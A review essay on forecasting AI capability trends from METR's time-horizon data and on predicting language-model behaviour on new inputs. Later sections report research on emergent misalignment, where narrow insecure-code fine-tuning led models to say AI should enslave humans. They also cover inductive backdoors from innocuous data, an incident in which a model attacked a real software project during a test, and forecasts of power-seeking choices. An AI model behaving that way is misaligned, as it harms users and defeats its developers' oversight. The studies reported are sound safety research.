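Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results: one exponential, two that can grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. The fastest curve reached them in November 2027 and December 2029, while the curve that levels off almost never reached one month. A member of METR's staff replied that some of the curves would fit the results of older models badly. Moss then added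 those results, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

We can compare some of these forecasts with what happened. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months, METR's original rate, would bring that to about 16 hours a year later. Doubling every 4.3 months, Moss's estimate of the recent rate, would bring it to about 33 hours. The reported 27 hours lies between the two and is about six times the highest ceiling under Ge and colleagues' S-curve. Changes in the tasks make the comparison rough but are unlikely to explain a factor of six.

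The recent exponential therefore did best over this year, while the older one was too low by about 40 per cent. Knowing that growth is exponential is of limited use unless we also know the rate, and the rate has changed before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated growth at ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth of ten times a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so growth had not yet slowed.

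Moss's four curves differ most after 2026, where they are still untested. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than the 3.7 to 5.1 months Moss gave for exponential growth. This could be a first sign of faster-than-exponential growth, or an effect of the new tasks.

There is also reason to expect progress to accelerate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, future doubling times will be shorter than past ones.

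Alexander suggests a default for people who distrust all such models: a trend that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In the version Alexander uses,

chance of lasting another t years = T ÷ (T + t)

The estimated chance that AI's rapid progress will end within two years depends on when that progress began. If it began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance is 1 − 7 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since about 2024, it is three years old and the chance is 40 per cent. Alexander's examples of premature S-curves, such as repeated forecasts that solar power was about to level off, are also a selection of cases where growth continued. Alexander also mentions airspeed records, which did level off.

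### The same progress in different units

All these arguments depend on hours being the right scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can call progress exponential only if we measure it on a scale where each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. No existing measure of AI ability has this property.

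A made-up example shows how much depends on the scale. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, and success depends on task length as in METR's formula, with β again equal to 0.6:

| Months | Horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 14% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 86% |
| 36 | 512 hours | 9 | 97% |

For the same models, the horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings grows linearly, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Hours have a practical advantage because they relate to the amount of human work a model might replace. But anyone who says that ability itself grows exponentially has to show that going from two hours to four is twice as large an improvement as going from one to two.

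The length of tasks a model can complete, measured in hours, can grow exponentially even if each improvement in the model's error rate is smaller than the last. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and others on this effect. Suppose a task fails at the first mistake and every step carries the same risk. A model that makes mistakes in 1 per cent of steps then has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 per cent the figure is 138, and at 0.25 per cent it is 277, so each halving of the error rate doubles the length. But if the error rate cannot fall below 0.1 per cent, the length at which the model has an even chance cannot exceed 693 steps, and the exponential becomes an S-curve.

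The time a person needs for a task is also an uneven measure of how hard the task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula.

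Outside that region the relationship was close to METR's assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the data. But they point out that the relationship may not hold for tasks longer than the longest now available, which take about 30 hours. Horizons could stall while models improve as fast as ever if difficulty rises steeply beyond that length, or jump after a modest improvement if difficulty hardly rises.

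A trend can also change on one measure but not on another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a case in which OpenAI's figures for perplexity, another way of expressing prediction loss, departed from their trend while two general indexes of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

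### What METR warns against

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, published a list for METR of the limitations of its time-horizon estimates. One is that the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so small differences between models mean little. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain, since METR (2026) had measured this for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

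Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, so they resemble the tasks that companies use to train models. Real work more often depends on context and on other people. None of METR's tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so Kwa thought it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

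A 50 per cent horizon of one hour, for example, does not mean that people can delegate all tasks shorter than an hour. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

Evidence from outside the standard tasks suggests that these warnings matter. METR's November report included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

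Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, Naam's estimates from the trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam had to derive these estimates from another index of ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Kwa's warning about different kinds of work also gives reason to expect a large gap, and the horizons could still grow equally fast despite it. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. This challenges the trend more than the gap does, but it rests on only four months of data from one company.

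### Why the trend is still useful

Most of the known errors affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. This is because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves the rate of growth unchanged. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

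An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Kwa notes that if METR has systematically misjudged the long tasks that nobody timed, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Giving harder tasks to more skilled people could also distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this.

Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed widely. The original rate of one doubling every six or seven months put a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the current rate continued from 27 hours, models would reach that horizon around September 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes forecasts for 2026 that looked much too cautious a month later. Forecasters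 who expected an early slowdown have so far done worse than those who extended the recent trend, so the trend is a sensible starting point for the next few months. For a year or more ahead, it supports a wide range of forecasts, which people should revise with each new measurement.

Even a correct forecast of the horizon would not identify which tasks a model will fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user cannot tell from human completion time alone which of these groups a new two-hour task belongs to.

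## What each account predicts about behaviour in new situations

Knowing how a model gets its answers might help predict which tasks it will fail, because a rule, a memory of similar cases and a collection of heuristics should each fail on different inputs.

### Rules, exemplars and heuristics on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a model has to decode a message in which each letter has been moved forward thirteen places in the alphabet. A model with a guiding rule moves each letter back thirteen places, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. It should fail more often on long messages, because each letter adds a small risk of error. A model that relies on exemplars compares the coded words with ones it has seen, so it should do well on common words and replace rare ones with common words that look similar. A model with a bag of heuristics might combine clues from word lengths, frequent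 letters and the topic of the sentence. It should succeed where enough clues agree, and many of its wrong answers should be partly right.

Similar reasoning gives predictions for other tasks:

| Change in the input | Guiding rule | Exemplars | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer in the training data | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, because fewer remembered cases support the answer | Accuracy falls where training built few useful heuristics |
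| Longer | Accuracy falls steadily as slips add up | Accuracy falls sharply beyond the lengths in the training data | Accuracy falls sharply beyond the range the heuristics cover |
| Reworded | No change, unless the model no longer recognises the task | Depends on which cases the new wording resembles | One version may fail while similar ones succeed |
| Further from familiar cases | No change within the range of the rule | Accuracy falls gradually, and wrong answers are right for a similar case | Accuracy is uneven, and wrong answers are often partly right |

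The exemplar and heuristic columns both predict lower accuracy on unusual inputs, so the kind of error often distinguishes them better than the error rate does. The table describes pure cases, but a model may combine a rule with memory, which could explain GPT-J's preference for frequent nouns. A model may also apply a rule imprecisely, which could explain errors in comparing similar lengths.

### The same cipher with likelier answers

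McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested the effect of frequency directly. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should find a task easier when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode the thirteen-place cipher, to put reversed sentences back in order and to translate from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". The table shows GPT-4's accuracy:

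| Task | Answer is likely text | Answer is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Restore reversed sentences | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |

In the cipher test, the coded messages in the two groups were about equally improbable, so the difference came from the answers. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and reached the same conclusion.

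The explanation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer given the coded text) is proportional to P(coded text given the answer) × P(answer)

A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a probability of zero in the first factor, so the second would make no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some wrong answers a probability above zero, and the second factor then favours the likelier text. For example, McCoy and colleagues changed "Well, if they don't come, so be it" to "Well, if they don't code, so be it" and encoded the result. Suppose "come" is 1,000 times as likely as "code" in that sentence. If the model's decoding favours "code" by 100 to 1, "come" is still 10 times as likely overall. If its decoding favours "code" by 100,000 to 1, "code" is 100 times as likely overall.

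On altered sentences like this one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". With a ten-place shift, which is much rarer on the internet, GPT-4 often wrote a famous quotation unrelated to the message, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts this when the decoding provides hardly any evidence.

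The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82 per cent) and descending order (80 per cent), two phrases that are about equally common, so reversing an order is not harder in itself.

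These results are evidence against the model applying an exact rule to every letter or list alike. They are compatible with the model combining the results of an inexact rule with a preference for likely text. GPT-4's wrong answers on the thirteen-place cipher differed from the correct ones by only about 3 characters on average, against 68 for the ten-place cipher, so it was evidently able to partly decode the thirteen-place cipher, which is more common. McCoy and colleagues changed only the inputs and did not examine the mechanism. They also asked for immediate answers in most of their tests, because they were claiming that some inputs are harder than others, not that models cannot handle them.

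### What reasoning changes

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the least and most likely answers was no smaller.

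The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared with o1, but its accuracy was close to 100 per cent on many tasks, which could have hidden a difference between rare and common ones. When all the words in a list began with *i*, which makes sorting harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used many more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. Reasoning can therefore make a model's accuracy look more like a rule-follower's, even when rare tasks still need more tokens.

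Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat on the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which found that models did much better on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive problems, even though many of the counterintuitive ones needed only elementary methods. Models that reasoned in writing generally did better. But counterintuitive problems mislead people too, so the training text probably contains many wrong answers to them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models failed because such problems are rare in the training text or because the models had learned people's mistakes.

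Reasoning also makes outputs longer, which gives errors more chances to occur. The table's prediction that a rule-follower's accuracy falls steadily with length assumes that one slip does not cause another. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), models were more likely to get the next part of a long answer wrong the more of the earlier parts they had got wrong. The effect appeared in most of the tasks, though it was much weaker for code, and reasoning models showed it too despite being much more accurate overall. A long answer may therefore go badly wrong after one slip instead of containing a few scattered errors. But some problems may also be hard throughout, which would produce early and late mistakes without one causing the other.

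### Four versions of an easy question

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much rewording affects current models' answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four easy questions, some of which include an image. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

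The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. For the same five models, this chance averaged 86 per cent.

That figure suggests that failures depend mostly on the particular question. The five models' average on a single try was 96.9 per cent. If a model either had the skill a family tests or lacked it, it would always pass or always fail the whole family, and the stricter score would also be about 97 per cent. If each attempt could fail independently, the score would be 0.969 to the power of 16, or 60 per cent. If a model always passed or always failed each question, regardless of the other three in the family, the score would be 0.969 to the power of 4, or 88 per cent. The actual score is close to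 88 per cent.

Kelly and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. For the top twelve models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had only one question that the model failed. Chance also played a part, since about half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

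Different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions combined produced only 11 wrong answers. A bag of heuristics could explain this if different models had learned similar cues and some detail of that version made several of those cues favour the wrong answer. The exemplar account better explains another group of errors. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

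However, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. A model that miscounts overlapping keys may have a sound rule for counting but fail to detect every key. On questions about mathematics and symbols, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3 per cent on the stricter measure. Reasoning mattered far more on these questions than on images. Lowering the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon cut its strict score from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision.

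The questions are also not typical of everyday use, because the researchers kept only those that had made at least one earlier model fail. Four people each answered one question from every family, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were correct. The researchers did not test whether people stay consistent across all four versions, so the study does not show that people would do better than the best models on the stricter measure.

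### From insecure code to harmful advice

Rewording a question tests whether a skill extends to similar cases. Developers also need to know how far a change in behaviour will spread, because they train models on limited examples and then use them in many other situations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general.

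In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

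Three comparisons help to identify the cause. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not become broadly misaligned either. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the models responded to the apparent intention behind the code.

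At least two rules fit the original training examples: "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "act like an assistant who wants to harm the user". A model that had learned only the narrow rule should give no harmful advice about medicine or marriage, while one that followed the broad rule everywhere should give it nearly all the time. Giving harmful advice 20 per cent of the time is inconsistent with both predictions.

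Similarity to the training examples also mattered. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code. In another experiment, they trained models to continue lists of numbers, using continuations written by a model that had been told to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave more misaligned answers when the format of a question was closer to that of the training examples. The behaviour spread much further than an exemplar account would suggest, since a question about marriage hardly resembles a coding request. But it also became less common as prompts became less like the training examples, which a rule-based account would not predict.

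### Which generalisation training selects

Harmless training data can also change behaviour broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned models on obsolete 19th-century bird names. The models then behaved in other contexts as if it were the 19th century. One cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In another experiment, a model learned 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that 200 dry answers about economics with a left-wing or right-wing slant shifted a model's views on distant topics in the same direction.

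Pretraining is a plausible explanation. A model that has learned to predict text by many kinds of writers can already imitate a Victorian naturalist or a malicious adviser. Fine-tuning can fit all the new examples by making the model more likely to imitate one of them. To learn only the narrow behaviour, the model would also have to learn where that behaviour stops, such as using old names for birds but modern facts about everything else, and the training examples don't reward this.

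Some evidence suggests that the broad solution is easier to reach. According to the blog Intelligibberish, a 2026 paper found that the broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and survived disturbances better, and that separate training runs arrived at the same internal representation of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong run that had a similar or lower training loss and stayed better aligned on broad questions. Their search was limited, and other data or methods might lead to the narrow solution.

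The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers are less likely to publish a result in which a model learns old bird names and changes in no other way. The cases show that broad changes can happen, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning causes them. The comparison with requested insecure code shows how sensitive the outcome is to context. A developer who looked only at the code could not have predicted which of the two models would become hostile.

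### What models say they value

Asking a model about its values might seem a simpler way to predict its behaviour, and the answers are stable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that eight of nine models always gave the same answer to different wordings of a question about values, while people did so about 85 per cent of the time. By this measure, the models look more like rule-followers than people do.

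A model can apply a principle consistently when it answers questions and still not act on it, just as it can define a concept and fail to use it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents in that test had open internet access and some safety filters were off. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its values therefore shows only how it answers such questions, so finding out whether it acts on its answers requires a test that gives it a chance to act.

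### Predicting from goals and character

Some people would reply that nobody needs to know the mechanism to predict behaviour well. A chess player expects an opponent to escape from check without knowing anything about the opponent's brain. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as having beliefs and goals, and works out what it would be rational for such a system to do.

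McCoy and colleagues successfully predicted model behaviour without identifying a mechanism. They considered what next-word prediction rewards, inferred which inputs should be hard, and then tested the models. In all seven pairs of common and rare tasks in the 2023 study, the models did better on the common one, as predicted. But the method predicted which task would be harder, not by how much. It also considered only pretraining, although later training can change the result, as the much smaller effect of task frequency in o1 shows.

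A description of character can cover more kinds of behaviour. Someone who has seen the model trained on insecure code give malicious advice about medicine could reasonably expect malicious advice about money too, which would not follow from "it writes insecure code". But the description is a poor guide to any single answer, because about 80 per cent of the model's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

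A model's character is also much easier to recognise afterwards than to foresee. Intelligibberish reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict that narrow harmful training would produce broad misalignment. A description of character can summarise what a system has done without showing when the description will stop being true, as can the remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early".

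### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Another approach is to measure how often a behaviour occurs and extrapolate. This can miss rare behaviours, because developers may test thousands of prompts while a popular model answers billions. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it should occur about a thousand times in a billion.

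Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with this by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that it produces the behaviour. This is useful even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because some prompts come closer to producing it than others. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. Their formula amounts to

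−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

p(n) is the probability that the worst of n prompts produces the behaviour, and the researchers fit c and k to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose this probability is one in 1,000,000 for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. In base-10 logarithms, the left side falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds. It should be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which means the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

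Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts, and 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance about safety. This happened 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

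They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles, such as health assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no role in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model that chooses an acceptable option in a questionnaire may also act differently when it has real tools.

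The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, a much smaller increase than the jump from a test to billions of prompts. Extrapolation can therefore reveal rare results of familiar kinds of input, but it is little help in predicting behaviour on new kinds.

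*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains one model, the forecaster, to predict another model's behaviour. The forecaster reads one of the other model's answers and predicts how often that model would give the same answer again, or how the answer would change if part of the question were deleted. This approach can estimate the effect of changing a prompt without explaining how the model produces its answers, but the forecaster also has to generalise, and it may do so using its own rules, exemplars or heuristics.

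### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Knowing the mechanism should help most when new inputs differ in kind from the old ones. For example, the wiring of the eight-digit binary circuit shows that it will drop a digit from large sums, which its results on small sums don't reveal.

No one has such a complete description of a large language model, and partial knowledge of the internals does not always improve a forecast. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating how likely small transformers are to produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. One method extrapolated from the scores the model gives to possible outputs. The other searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for how unusual those inputs are. Both did better than random sampling, and the search method did best.

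Mechanistic studies have had most success in predicting what happens when researchers change a network. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, could predict which sums would suffer when they removed a heuristic, but not which ones the model would get wrong in normal use. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer to forecasting conduct. From a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This may help researchers identify some of the risky questions in advance, although the correlation does not explain why the training has that effect.
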